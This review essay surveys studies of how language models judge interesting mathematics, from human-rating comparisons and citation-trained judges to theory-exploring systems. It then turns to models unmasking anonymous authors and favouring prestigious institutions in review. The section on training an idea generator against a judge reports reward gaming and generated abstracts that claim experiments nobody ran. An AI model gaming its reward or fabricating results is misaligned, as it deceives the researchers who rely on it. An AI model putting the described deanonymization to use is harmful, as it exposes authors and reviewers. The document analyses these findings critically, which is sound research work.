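A model can agree with people's average ratings more closely than two halves of the sample agree with each other. Suppose every problem has a true average, which is the rating it would get from an unlimited number of similar people. Each half of the sample estimates these averages with some random error, and both sets of errors lower the agreement between the halves. A model that gave the true averages would have no such error, and it would be compared with people's averages from the whole sample, which are more accurate than those from either half.

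The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, estimates how well this ideal model would score. If *r* is the correlation between the two halves, the ideal model's *R*² is

2*r* / (1 + *r*).

Here *r* is √0.72, or about 0.85, which gives an *R*² of about 0.92. So 0.72 is not a real ceiling, and the best model still had room to improve. But with only 18 problems, all these numbers are rough.

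A good *R*² is also fairly easy to get. Nearly everyone finds 28 + 13 dull, so a model can get part of its score by separating trivial problems from the rest. *R*² also ignores constant differences, so a model that rated every problem exactly 20 points too high would still have a perfect *R*².

### Disagreement about spread

An average hides whether everybody gave a problem 50 or half the people gave it 10 and the other half 90. To compare the full range of ratings, Mishra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points by which one would have to move the ratings in one set to turn it into the other, moving them as little as possible. For two sets of *n* ratings, one sorts both from lowest to highest, pairs them off and averages the differences:

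*W* = (|*x*₁ − *y*₁| + |*x*₂ − *y*₂| + … + |*xₙ* − *yₙ*|) / *n*.

Suppose four people rate a problem 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model rates it 50 four times. Both averages are 50, but the differences are 30, 10, 10 and 30, so the distance is 20. A model could also have a distance of 20 if its ratings had the right spread but were all 20 points too high.

Even two random halves of the participants were 9.5 points apart on average, because small groups differ by chance. The table gives each model's distance from the people's ratings at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The last column shows how closely each model's ratings of interest followed its own ratings of difficulty at temperature 1, the only setting that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 allow.

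| Model | Distance at temperature 1 | Distance at temperature 0.3 | *R*² between interest and difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 19.0 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 18.5 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 0.90 |
| QwQ 32B | 18.1 | 19.3 | 0.93 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 18.3 | 19.5 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 235B Thinking | 19.8 | 20.4 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 20.2 | 21.3 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.7 | 22.0 | 0.88 |
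| Llama 4 Scout | 21.1 | 21.4 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | – | 0.86 |
| Qwen 235B Instruct | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.86 |
| o3 | 21.9 | – | 0.96 |

Most models differed from the people about twice as much as the people differed from each other. Only Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023 that is much worse at mathematics than o3 or GPT-5, had a confidence interval that overlapped with the human baseline.

The temperature results suggest that much of Mistral 7B's humanlike variety comes from its uncertainty about what to write. At temperature 1, a model chooses each word with the probability it has calculated, so this uncertainty produces varied ratings. Lower temperatures favour the most likely words. If a model gives one rating a probability of 60% and another 40%, lowering the temperature to 0.3 changes these to about 79% and 21%. This change in temperature raised Mistral 7B's distance from 12.4 to 19.0,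 while no other model's distance rose by more than 3 points.

Newer models may vary less because, after learning to predict text, they receive training that rewards correct or preferred answers. This could teach a model to repeat one answer, including on questions of taste. The study can't confirm this, because the models differ in size and age as well as training.

### Combining models

Mishra and colleagues then pooled the ratings of different models, trying every combination of two or more. The best pool contained the three Mistral models and o3. Its ratings were at a distance of 9.07 from the participants' ratings, about the same as the distance between two halves of the participants. Since 12 models can form 4,083 combinations, the best one might have won by luck. To check, the researchers chose the best pool on some of the problems and tested it on the others. The winning combination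 varied, but the distance stayed at about 9.1.

o3 appears in all three of the best pools, although it had the worst distance on its own. A model whose ratings cluster too narrowly in the wrong place can still improve a pool by supplying ratings that the other models rarely give. Suppose again that four people give ratings of 20, 40, 60 and 80. A model that always answers 30 has a distance of 25 from them, and so does one that always answers 70. Together they give two ratings of 30 and two of 70, and the distance falls to 10. Adding models doesn't always help, since models from the same developer tend to give similar ratings. Pooling GPT-5 with o3 gave a distance of 20.6, the worst of any combination.

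Pooling could help a system that suggests problems to many different people. But the models in a pool disagree because their developers built them differently, so their disagreements need not reflect the reasons people disagree. Neither imaginary model in the example contains the information that anyone would rate the problem 20.

### Interest, difficulty and reasons

A model can partly match people's ratings of interest by rating difficulty instead, because people tend to find very easy problems dull. The models seem to rely on difficulty more than people do. Mishra and colleagues calculated the *R*² between each participant's ratings of interest and difficulty. The average was 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so people varied widely in how closely their interest followed difficulty. DeepSeek R1, QwQ, Qwen Thinking and o3, which all write out long chains of reasoning before they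 answer, had values of 0.90 or more.

This comparison may exaggerate the difference. Each participant gave one rating of each kind per problem, while each model gave 20. If the models' figures are based on averages of those 20 ratings, averaging will have reduced random variation and raised the correlation. *R*² also has no sign, so a person who prefers easy problems can have the same value as one who prefers hard problems.

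The reasoning models also tended to write longer chains of reasoning about the competition problems they rated more interesting. The researchers suggest that length could roughly measure a model's interest. But the models wrote more about problems they rated harder too, so length may mostly reflect difficulty. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, length and interest were not linked.

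To study why people find problems interesting, one of the researchers surveyed 48 participants at the 2024 Olympiad. Most problems received only one or two responses, too few to compare people's and models' ratings of individual problems. The researchers therefore compared answers to a general question about how important 11 factors are in making a problem interesting, such as a surprising result or an elegant solution. The competitors' answers for each factor ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times, chose only one or two of the options for each factor. Only Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B matched the spread of the competitors' answers well.

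However, people and models got slightly different questions. The survey asked competitors how important each factor was for a problem to be interesting "to you", but the models' version left out "to you". A mathematician asked a general question 50 times would probably repeat the same answer too, even knowing that colleagues disagree.

When the competitors explained their ratings of particular problems, they most often chose three reasons: a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needed no sophisticated theorems, and an elegant solution. The main results in Mathlib, by contrast, tend to rest on long chains of earlier theorems. Olympiad rules exclude advanced mathematics, so competitors may have learned to enjoy the kind of problem they train on, and a model that matched their ratings perfectly might be a poor judge of research.

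### Problems that models wrote

Mishra and colleagues also asked Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 to write 30 interesting competition problems each. They discarded 12 that were contradictory or had no proper answer, all written by Mistral 7B. They then selected 24 of the remaining problems, and 30 new participants each rated 12 of these without knowing that models had written them.

The average ratings were 59.4 for Mistral 7B, 62.5 for o3 and 62.8 for Qwen, with no significant difference between them. The highest-rated problem, from Qwen, had an average rating of 82.6. It was to count the four-digit numbers that are "balanced", meaning that the digits in odd positions have the same sum as those in even positions.

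One of Mistral 7B's problems received a surprisingly high average rating of 75.3. It gives a few equations and asks for the remainder when *d* is divided by *i*. As printed, the equations give *d* = 11.4 and *i* = 3, so the question makes little sense as a problem about whole-number remainders. The researchers' check missed this, and the raters either missed it too or didn't mind. Ratings from people who have thought only briefly about a problem may therefore be a poor guide to whether it is worth solving.

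The models were much worse at predicting people's opinions of the new problems. GPT OSS 120B did best, but the correlation between its ratings and people's was only 0.34, which could be due to chance. For the original problems, the best correlation was about 0.88 (the square root of 0.78). A model's success on the original problems also didn't predict its success on the new ones.

Part of this drop may come from the choice of problems, since the new set had no equivalent of 28 + 13 to make the task easier. Mishra and colleagues point to another possible cause. They turned each problem's text into numbers that represent its meaning, and found that the problems written by models mostly formed separate groups from those in the school competitions. Models may have learned to judge the kinds of problem that people write and discuss without learning a more general sense of interest. Any system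 that generates problems and selects the best ones would be judging the kind of material on which these models did badly.

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have repeated the study with models released in 2026 or with research mathematicians as the raters. The closest evidence about researchers comes from a 2024 study outside mathematics by Gu and Krenn, which Gangloff cites. Leaders of research groups rated scientific ideas, and GPT-4o predicted which ones they found interesting about as well as a model trained on such ratings. GPT-4o's AUROC was about 0.67 and the trained model's was 0.64, but the trained model was more accurate about the ideas it ranked highest.

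### A population and its members

A model of the mathematical community should include how mathematicians differ. The narrow ratings in Mishra and colleagues' study don't show whether the language models can predict these differences, because the researchers asked them how interesting the problems were, not how people would rate them. A model that always answers 50 might still be able to predict that some people would answer 20 and others 80. To test this, one could ask it to predict what share of mathematicians would give each rating, and compare the prediction with a survey.

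A model could match the spread of human ratings on every problem and still misrepresent how individual tastes combine. Suppose half of a group love problem A and dislike problem B, while the other half feel the opposite. A program could reproduce the ratings of each problem by tossing a coin for each rating, writing 90 for heads and 10 for tails. With enough tosses, its Wasserstein distance from the group's ratings would be close to zero. But its ratings would imply that a quarter of the group love both problems and a quarter dislike both, when nobody does either. Mistral 7B's ratings may have the same flaw, since each one was a separate answer rather than one of several opinions from the same imagined person.

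The survey of the Sylvester–Gallai proof suggests a better test. Inglis and Aberdein found that mathematicians who thought the proof was both precise and useful mostly also found it beautiful, while those who thought it useful but imprecise mostly didn't. A researcher could give a model one person's ratings of precision and utility and ask it to predict that person's rating of beauty. Knowing the average wouldn't help the model tell the two groups apart, and a stereotype about research fields probably wouldn't either, since field did not reliably predict the ratings.

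A judge that perfectly reproduced the average opinion would give the Sylvester–Gallai proof a mediocre mark for beauty, although nearly a third of the mathematicians rated it above the midpoint. If many mathematicians used the same judge to decide what to read or work on, they could neglect results that a minority loves in favor of results that nobody dislikes. Mishra and colleagues suggest that models' choices may also influence people's later judgments. Mathematicians' aesthetic judgments already tend to follow other people's, so a widely used judge might become more accurate over time simply because its users came to agree with it.

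## Training models to judge and seek interesting mathematics

The language models in these surveys acquired their taste as a by-product of learning to predict text. Developers can also train a system specifically to judge mathematics or to look for interesting mathematics, but they then need a score for it to optimize. A programmer can write the score by hand, a model can learn it from records of what researchers valued, or a system can develop it while exploring. People's choices matter a great deal even in systems that explore on their own.

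### Rules written by hand

Douglas Lenat's AM, or Automated Mathematician (1976), explored elementary set theory and number theory with 243 hand-written rules of thumb. Some of these rated how interesting a concept was, for instance by how many examples it had or by its links to other highly rated concepts. AM used the ratings to choose what to explore next, and rediscovered the prime numbers this way. Gangloff describes how Lenat's later program EURISKO could also rate and modify its own rules. If a rule had often led to interesting concepts, EURISKO could create more specialised versions of it.

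Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti (1988) used a large collection of example graphs, which are networks of points and links, to make conjectures about graphs in general. It kept a conjecture only if earlier ones did not already imply it. For example, if it had already conjectured that *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c* for every graph, it would discard *a* ≤ *c*. This filter removes redundant conjectures, but it does not ensure that the remaining ones are interesting.

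Simon Colton's program HR (2000) combined several scores to rate how interesting a concept is. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) rewrote some of them as short formulas in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. *Applicability* is the share of known cases that are examples of a concept. Of the numbers from 1 to 100, 50 are even and 25 are prime, so evenness scores 0.5 and primality 0.25. The useless property of being equal to oneself scores 1. *Comprehensibility* is 1 divided by the number of steps it takes to construct the concept, and *productivity* is the share of the theory that the program has built directly from it.

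Such rules reflect the programmer's taste, and anyone can read them and disagree. But programmers can include only what they know how to calculate, which leaves out much of taste if Poincaré was right.

### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use citations instead of hand-written rules. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and measure a paper's impact by its expected number of citations.

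They began with 2.1 million arXiv papers published up to the end of 2024. Raw citation counts would favour older papers and larger fields, so they paired papers from the same subcategory, such as number theory, and from about the same time. They kept a pair only if the gap in citations was at least eight and at least 30% of the more cited paper's total. A pair with 40 and 30 citations, for example, was excluded because the gap is only 25% of 40. This left 720,341 pairs, of which 83% were in physics and only 4.5%, or 32,182, were in mathematics.

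The trained model, Scientific Judge, gets the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers. It writes out its reasoning, then picks the paper it predicts has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training uses group relative policy optimisation, described earlier, with eight attempts at each pair. The developers never specify what makes a paper successful, so the model has to learn which reasons predict citations.

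To test the judge, Tong and colleagues showed it each pair of papers in both orders and counted a success only if it chose the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 6.4% on mathematics before training, well below chance, and 66.7% afterwards, so part of its improvement came from learning to answer consistently.

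Their best judge started from Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Training raised its score on mathematics papers from 79.9% to 89.7%, compared with 84.8% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test pairs were easier than many of the training pairs, because in each test pair one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more.

Qwen3-30B's training data might have shown which of these older papers had become famous, so papers from 2025 are a better test. On those, the mathematics score rose from 77.9% to 86.5%, a gain of nine pairs out of only 104. Because these papers had less than 19 months to collect citations, the result shows that the judge can predict quick recognition, but not that it can predict the lasting usefulness Shor had in mind.

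Much of the judge's skill may not be specific to mathematics. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B only on computer science papers, it still improved on mathematics, to 83.3%. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 87.3% on mathematics after training on computer science alone and 86.8% after training on every field. The two disciplines may have similar standards for good research, or the models may have learned general citation patterns, such as people citing widely applicable methods more than narrow ones.

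### What citations measure besides merit

Mathematicians cite a paper when they admire its main theorem, but also when they need a standard definition, a convenient survey or a technical lemma. A paper on a crowded topic has more potential citers than an equally good one on a quiet topic. Matching papers by subcategory only partly corrects for this, since a subcategory such as number theory contains both crowded and quiet topics. Because the minimum gap is eight citations, a paper with seven can never be the preferred one in a training pair, however good it is.

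One of Tong and colleagues' examples shows how a judge can predict citations without assessing merit. The judge had to choose between a paper on a tool for extracting structured information from text and Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models. It correctly chose the report, partly because of its "brand power". The judge had no list of authors but inferred the company from the name Gemini. Reputation can therefore influence a judge that sees only titles and abstracts, and can influence it more if it recognises authors from their writing.

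To check how much reputation mattered, Tong and colleagues collected 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer science faculty member and 245 pairs on especially similar topics. Training improved both Qwen3 models they tested by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these pairs. The shared researcher's fame can't explain the improvement on the first set, though the papers may have had different co-authors. The first set also covers only computer science faculty, so it doesn't show how much reputation contributes to the results in mathematics.

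The judge can also predict other kinds of success. The 30-billion-parameter version scored 88.5% at telling highly rated submissions to a machine learning conference from poorly rated ones. It scored 86.3% at predicting which of two papers had received more online attention, as measured by the company Altmetric from news, social media and other sources. Papers that reviewers admire probably also get more attention, so we can't tell from these results whether the judge recognises quality or popularity. Testing it on pairs where reviewers preferred one paper and the public paid more attention to the other would help to separate the two.

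### Writing for the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. The Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight possible follow-ups, each with its own title and abstract. The judge compares every proposal with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. Each proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

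*r* = wins / 7.

A proposal that beats five of the other seven gets about 0.71, and training makes proposals like it more likely.

Three other language models then compared the Thinker's proposals with those of the same model before training. The trained 30-billion-parameter model's proposal won the majority vote 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time for papers published after those used in training.

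The citation data accounts for only part of this success. When an untrained model acted as the judge during training, the Thinker still won 73.0% of the time. Since 50% would mean no improvement, 23 of the 31.5 percentage points of improvement came without any training on citations. The untrained judge may already have had some ability to recognize valuable ideas. Alternatively, the Thinker may have learned to produce ideas that language models in general, including the three that evaluated it, rate highly.

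Using a judge to select ideas can help even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose its score for an idea is *v* + *e*, where *v* is the idea's real value and *e* is the judge's error. If the two are independent and follow normal distributions with variances σᵥ² and σₑ², an idea that scores *s* points above average is really better than average by

*s* × σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²).

With equal variances, on average only half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the average reflects real value. The best-scoring of eight ideas will typically score about two standard deviations of *v* above average, but its real value will be only about one standard deviation above. Choosing it is still much better than choosing at random.

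Training can do more damage, because the model learns to produce whatever raises its score. If a style of abstract increases *e* without affecting *v*, the model will shift its proposals towards that style, and the scores will go up while the ideas stay the same.

The three published examples, all about AI research, show signs of this danger. The abstracts from both before and after training report successful experiments that nobody had carried out. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the evaluating models, preferred one of the trained model's proposals partly because it was "better-branded". The equivalent in mathematics would be an abstract that announces a surprising connection between two fields that the model has not proved.

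Tong and colleagues defend their evaluation by noting that the three-model panel correctly predicted citations for 84.4% of pairs of published papers. But the panel may do worse on ideas written by a model, as the models in Mishra and colleagues' survey did on problems written by models. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the proposed ideas, so it's unclear whether the Thinker's research would be any better.

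Training a model to maximize predicted approval weakens the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep. A proof assistant can't replace that audit, because a proposal has no proof to check yet.

COMPOSE, a system by Busbib and Werman (2026) that Gangloff describes, also uses the community's behaviour as its standard. It generates theorems that might appear in future papers, and its developers score it by how well these match papers posted later. This method could give no credit for an excellent theorem that didn't appear in a later paper.

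### Exploring with an answer key

Tsoukalas and colleagues built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a mathematical theory from a few basic concepts. At each step, the program can make a definition using one of nine rules, make a conjecture using one of four others, or send a conjecture to an automated prover.

For example, the program can start with the successor function, which adds 1 to a number. Repeating this function gives addition, and repeating addition from zero gives multiplication. Multiplying a number by itself gives squaring. The program can then define "*x* divides *y*" to mean that *x* × *z* = *y* for some number *z*. It could also build endless definitions that nobody wants, so it needs a way to choose.

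FERMAT chooses using a scoring program, written in the programming language Python, that rates each concept in the current theory. The system tends to work with highly rated concepts and to prefer steps whose results would also get high ratings. Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted to find the best scoring program automatically, so they needed a reward to measure success. For each new item *m*, the reward is

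*R* = 1 if *m* is on a list of known mathematics, and 0 otherwise.

For number theory, the list contains 180 concepts, theorems and conjectures, mostly from a book of problems used to train the American International Mathematical Olympiad team. It also includes some famous conjectures, such as Goldbach's. A second list has 67 items about one finite field, a number system with 27 elements. The more listed items a scoring program leads the system to, the better the program is.

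The search method, EvoAbstract, imitates evolution. The language model GPT-4o-mini reads some of the best-scoring programs and writes new ones. FERMAT tests each new program by using it to explore, and the successful ones serve as examples for the next round. Every eight rounds, GPT-4o-mini also looks for useful pieces of code in the best programs and saves them for reuse. Without this last step, EvoAbstract is essentially FunSearch, an earlier method.

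The table shows the average number of listed items that the system found in 60 seconds from three starting points. The first consists of zero, the successor function and equality, and the second adds basic arithmetic. The figures for the two evolutionary methods come from the best program in each of four runs.

| Scoring method | Zero and successor | Arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
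| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Equal mix of HR's scores | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 programs | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Evolution clearly helped, especially with arithmetic. EvoAbstract's extra step didn't make a reliable difference, since FunSearch did better from two of the three starting points and EvoAbstract's results with arithmetic varied widely between runs. HR's novelty score, not shown in the table, did about as badly as random choice. This may be because the published formula gives the highest scores to concepts whose examples match those of many other concepts, and these are the least novel.

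The system rediscovered addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. When it started from arithmetic, it also found powers and prime numbers. It rarely found the theorems and conjectures on the list. By the time it reached the primes, it had usually produced so many other concepts that it seldom did anything useful with the primes. Even the best scoring programs could have odd preferences, such as rating equality so highly that the system produced many redundant statements.

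### How human taste gets back in

Tsoukalas and colleagues' system learned its measure of interestingness from human choices, although Gangloff writes that it learns this independently of what humans select. Nobody rated its discoveries one by one, but a concept earned a reward only if it was on a list taken from a textbook. The scoring programs therefore evolved to find concepts that humans had already chosen, and a discovery new to mathematics would have earned nothing, however important it was.

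The list also affects what counts as progress. The system can define even numbers as numbers divisible by 2 or as numbers that are double another number. Tsoukalas and colleagues included redundant versions like these so that the reward wouldn't depend on the path the system took. This makes learning easier, but the number of items found is therefore not quite the number of different ideas.

The system's rules also reflect human judgment. Following HR, Tsoukalas and colleagues prevented the system from producing statements such as "*P* implies *P*", which are true but pointless. They also chose which facts about a concept a scoring program could use, such as how many examples the concept has and how many other concepts depend on it.

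The language model that writes the programs brings in more human taste from its training text. For the comparison, GPT-4o was instructed to write a score that favours "characteristics that mathematicians would find interesting". But the programs it wrote in a single attempt were, on average, only slightly better than random choice. One of them gave high scores to complicated, well-connected concepts, which led the system to build ever more convoluted ones. GPT-4o could describe in general terms what mathematicians like, but this wasn't enough to find the right concepts. Most of the improvement came from repeatedly testing programs against the list.

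Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved the scoring programs and measured their success on the same lists, so a high score could partly reflect the peculiarities of one list. A stronger test would be to evolve a program on some parts of number theory and see whether it leads the system to textbook concepts in others.

### Rewards without a list of known theorems

Minimo, which Poesia, Broman and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no such list and trains only on its own conjectures and proofs. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, it explores many possible proofs and estimates how difficult a conjecture was from the probability of the steps it took. It treats conjectures that it can only just prove as interesting.

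Minimo also learns from failed proof attempts. Suppose it tries to prove that *a* × *b* = *b* × *a* and fails, but proves along the way that *a* × 0 = 0. Training then treats the attempt as a successful proof of the smaller result. This gives the model something to learn from early in training, even when almost all its attempts fail.

A conjecture that a system can barely prove is useful practice, but it needn't be interesting. A system that has just learned to multiply three-digit numbers might find four-digit multiplications difficult enough, then five-digit ones, and could go on like this forever. Gangloff points out that how hard a result is to prove depends as much on the prover as on the result. Minimo is also limited to the definitions it starts with, as Tsoukalas and colleagues note. If nested definitions give human mathematics its shape, as Aksenov and colleagues argue, Minimo can't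 develop the most important part of mathematics.

In *Learning to Discover Interesting Mathematics*, Patel, Rammal and colleagues (2026) use the ratio of proof length to statement length as a reward. According to Gangloff, they checked this measure against how much each theorem helps to compress the library. The reward needs no human ratings, but it can rank a routine calculation with a short statement and a long proof above Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, whose proof takes only a few lines. Patel and colleagues also note that the ratio doesn't capture the value of connecting distant fields.

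The ratio also depends on how the system organises its proofs. Suppose a theorem's statement has 20 symbols and its proof has 1,000, giving a ratio of 50. If the system moves 900 symbols of the proof into a separate lemma, the main proof shrinks to about 100 symbols and the ratio falls to about 5. Maximising this ratio alone would therefore discourage the system from creating useful lemmas.

Aksenov and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this problem by expanding every definition and lemma before measuring the lengths. Fermat's Last Theorem would then score very highly, since its statement is elementary but its proof needs extensive theory about elliptic curves. But a system could raise its score by adding unnecessary steps to a proof, so the reward would have to use the shortest proof anyone can find.

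### Can a system do without human selection?

FERMAT's results give a rough idea of how well a system can do without an answer key. The comprehensibility measure favours concepts that take few steps to build, and nobody adjusted it to fit the list. From the simplest starting point, it achieved 64% of the best evolved program's improvement over random choice, compared with 34% for the finite field and 21% for arithmetic. A preference for simplicity therefore recovers some of what textbook authors chose, but much less where there is more mathematics to choose from.

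Even this may overstate how useful simplicity is as a guide, because most of the listed concepts are elementary. The main ideas of modern algebraic geometry take very many steps to define, so a preference for simple concepts would be much less help in finding them.

A low score on such a list wouldn't prove that a system had no taste, though, because the system might have developed good mathematics that people haven't thought of. The two isolated groups of mathematicians in Barkeshli and colleagues' thought experiment could do badly on each other's lists for the same reason. Comparing a system's choices with human ones can show that it has human taste, but can't identify good taste of a different kind.

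A better test might be whether a system's discoveries help to prove other statements. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes an agent that looks for useful theorems using only axioms and a rule of inference, and tests whether a language model finds more proofs when it can use those theorems as lemmas. This measures usefulness without relying on anyone's opinion of the theorems, but the result still depends on which problems the language model is given. If people choose the problems, theorems score well when they are useful for human mathematics, but if a program generates the problems at random, a theorem could score well by helping to prove thousands of uninteresting statements.

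## What models can tell about the people behind mathematical text

A system can learn which theorems people choose without learning anything about the people. Researchers have studied what language models have learned about people by giving the models unsigned papers, changing the names on manuscripts and training models to reproduce students' mistakes. Few of these studies used research mathematics, so it matters whether a model could have learned the same things from mathematical text or would have needed text from the wider web.

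### Who wrote the text

Many journals and conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and referees aren't told each other's names. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether language models can identify authors anyway. They gave a model a paper's title and abstract and asked it to rank five possible authors. One was the paper's last author, and the other four worked on similar topics. The open model Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first in 42% of cases, compared with 11% for human researchers.

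Twenty graduate researchers judged five machine learning papers each, ranking five candidate authors for every paper. They did worse than the 20% expected from guessing, and they ranked the true author last 39% of the time. Something about the candidates probably misled them, perhaps because the other four were better known for the topic. Chance is therefore a safer baseline for the model, which scored roughly twice as high.

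Much of the model's success came from matching topics to people. Its score rose to 69% when the other four candidates came from unrelated fields. The papers covered many disciplines, but Gloire and Mitra give separate results only for medicine and computer science, so their study doesn't show how well the method works in mathematics. The method would also need some changes there, because mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically and the last author has no special role.

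Gloire and Mitra used papers from 2024 and 2025 and removed any that resembled an earlier arXiv preprint, because a model might otherwise remember who wrote them. A recent publication date doesn't rule this out. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o-mini could correctly name who wrote six out of ten papers that a journal had published after the model's training. Preprints or news coverage had already linked the authors to the work.

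Newer models can identify an author without a list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access or samples of anyone's writing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, which had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. It also named at least one author for 46% of 120 new arXiv papers. On the recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence.

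The arXiv papers were all about computational linguistics, where long author lists are common and give a model many chances to name an author correctly. Mathematics papers give it fewer chances. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports an average of 2.1 authors across 78,625 mathematics papers.

How well a model can identify who wrote a text depends heavily on how much of that person's writing it has seen. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only people's names and asked how well it knew them. It later correctly attributed 92% of the short stories by writers it had said it knew well, but fewer than 2% of the texts by people it had said it didn't know at all. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 79% of comments in a Reddit forum about C++ and 13% in one about anthropology. These models seem to remember many individual writers, but that isn't the same as understanding how a community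 thinks.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, found a similar dependence on stored writing. They asked an agent based on GPT-4.1 to name 20 people who might have written a news article. With web search alone, the list included the true author 1.2% of the time. With a prepared database of journalists' earlier articles, this rose to 78.1%.

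Signed mathematics papers could supply such a store. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to identify authors across all of arXiv, using only the text of each paper and the names in its bibliography. It correctly attributed up to 73% of papers in sets with as many as 2,000 authors. The bibliography helps because researchers often cite themselves, but the study shows that a system can learn to recognise authors from a collection of their papers, without social media or biographies. Gangloff measured small but stable differences in which results authors prefer to highlight, and these might provide another clue.

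Linking a pseudonym to a real person usually requires information from elsewhere on the web. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built agents that summarise someone's posts and then search for a matching person. They tested the agents on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, after removing the links and other direct identifiers. The agents correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. People who link to their profiles probably take less care to stay anonymous than most, so the 67% may be too high for ordinary users.

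Lermen and colleagues also tested agents on interview transcripts in which 33 scientists described their past research. The agents appeared to identify nine of them, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. An interview about an unusual theorem could reveal its author in the same way, but only if a model connected the conversation with published work.

Recognising an author's writing is easier than imitating it. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave six models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked them to write that text in the person's style. A separate program then checked whether the imitation and the original appeared to have the same author. It attributed only 17% to 21% of the blog imitations to the original author, compared with about 95% of the imitations of news articles and emails.

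The high scores are weaker evidence of imitation than they seem, because four of the models passed about 94% of the time for news and 85% for emails without any writing samples. The program was probably responding mostly to content and genre, which the summary supplied. Mathematical papers are also formal and full of distinctive content, so a similar test could easily overstate how well a model imitates a mathematician. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

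### Who has standing

A researcher can test whether a model reviewer favours prestigious authors by changing only the name or institution on a paper. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, did this with nine models and 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They paired each paper with eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. Every model favoured the highly ranked universities more often than the lower-ranked ones, though most ratings didn't change. For accepted papers, GPT-4o-mini favoured the higher-ranked university in 15% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 6%, and rated them equally in the rest.

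A preference that doesn't show in a model's final rating may still appear in the average of the possible ratings weighted by probability, which Gangloff used to score theorems. If a famous affiliation changes the probabilities of ratings 6 and 7 from 60% and 40% to 55% and 45%, the most likely answer is still 6, but the average rises from 6.4 to 6.45. Macharla Vasu and colleagues calculated such averages for the open models. One small model, Ministral 8B, gave tied final ratings in 94% of comparisons, but its averages were higher for the highly ranked university in 69% and for the lower-ranked one in 27%. These percentages count even tiny differences, so they show that the preference is consistent but don't measure its size.

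The models also tended to favor senior researchers over undergraduates, and authors with 100 publications in leading venues over those with none. One review followed a mention of Carnegie Mellon University with "so that's a good sign". Another flagged a University of Lagos affiliation because it might mean limited resources.

In a larger experiment on fewer papers, Howell and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten published papers, one of them in applied mathematics. They attributed the papers to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious universities nearby. As editor, the model gave papers quality scores about 1% lower when they were attributed to the less prestigious universities. The penalty was 0.5% in the physical sciences, which included mathematics, and 1.7% in the social sciences. A single mathematics paper can't show whether reputation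 matters less in mathematics, but this would be plausible, since a reader can check a proof without trusting its author.

The size of the effect depends on how researchers present the information. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), telling AI referees that a paper came from a prestigious source raised its score by 0.25 points on average, while describing the source as low-prestige lowered it by 0.72. An explicit description is a much stronger hint than a university's name on the title page. Models can also defer to authority on questions with a definite answer. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) used questions from science, law and medicine, and found that endorsements from people with greater expertise swayed models more easily.

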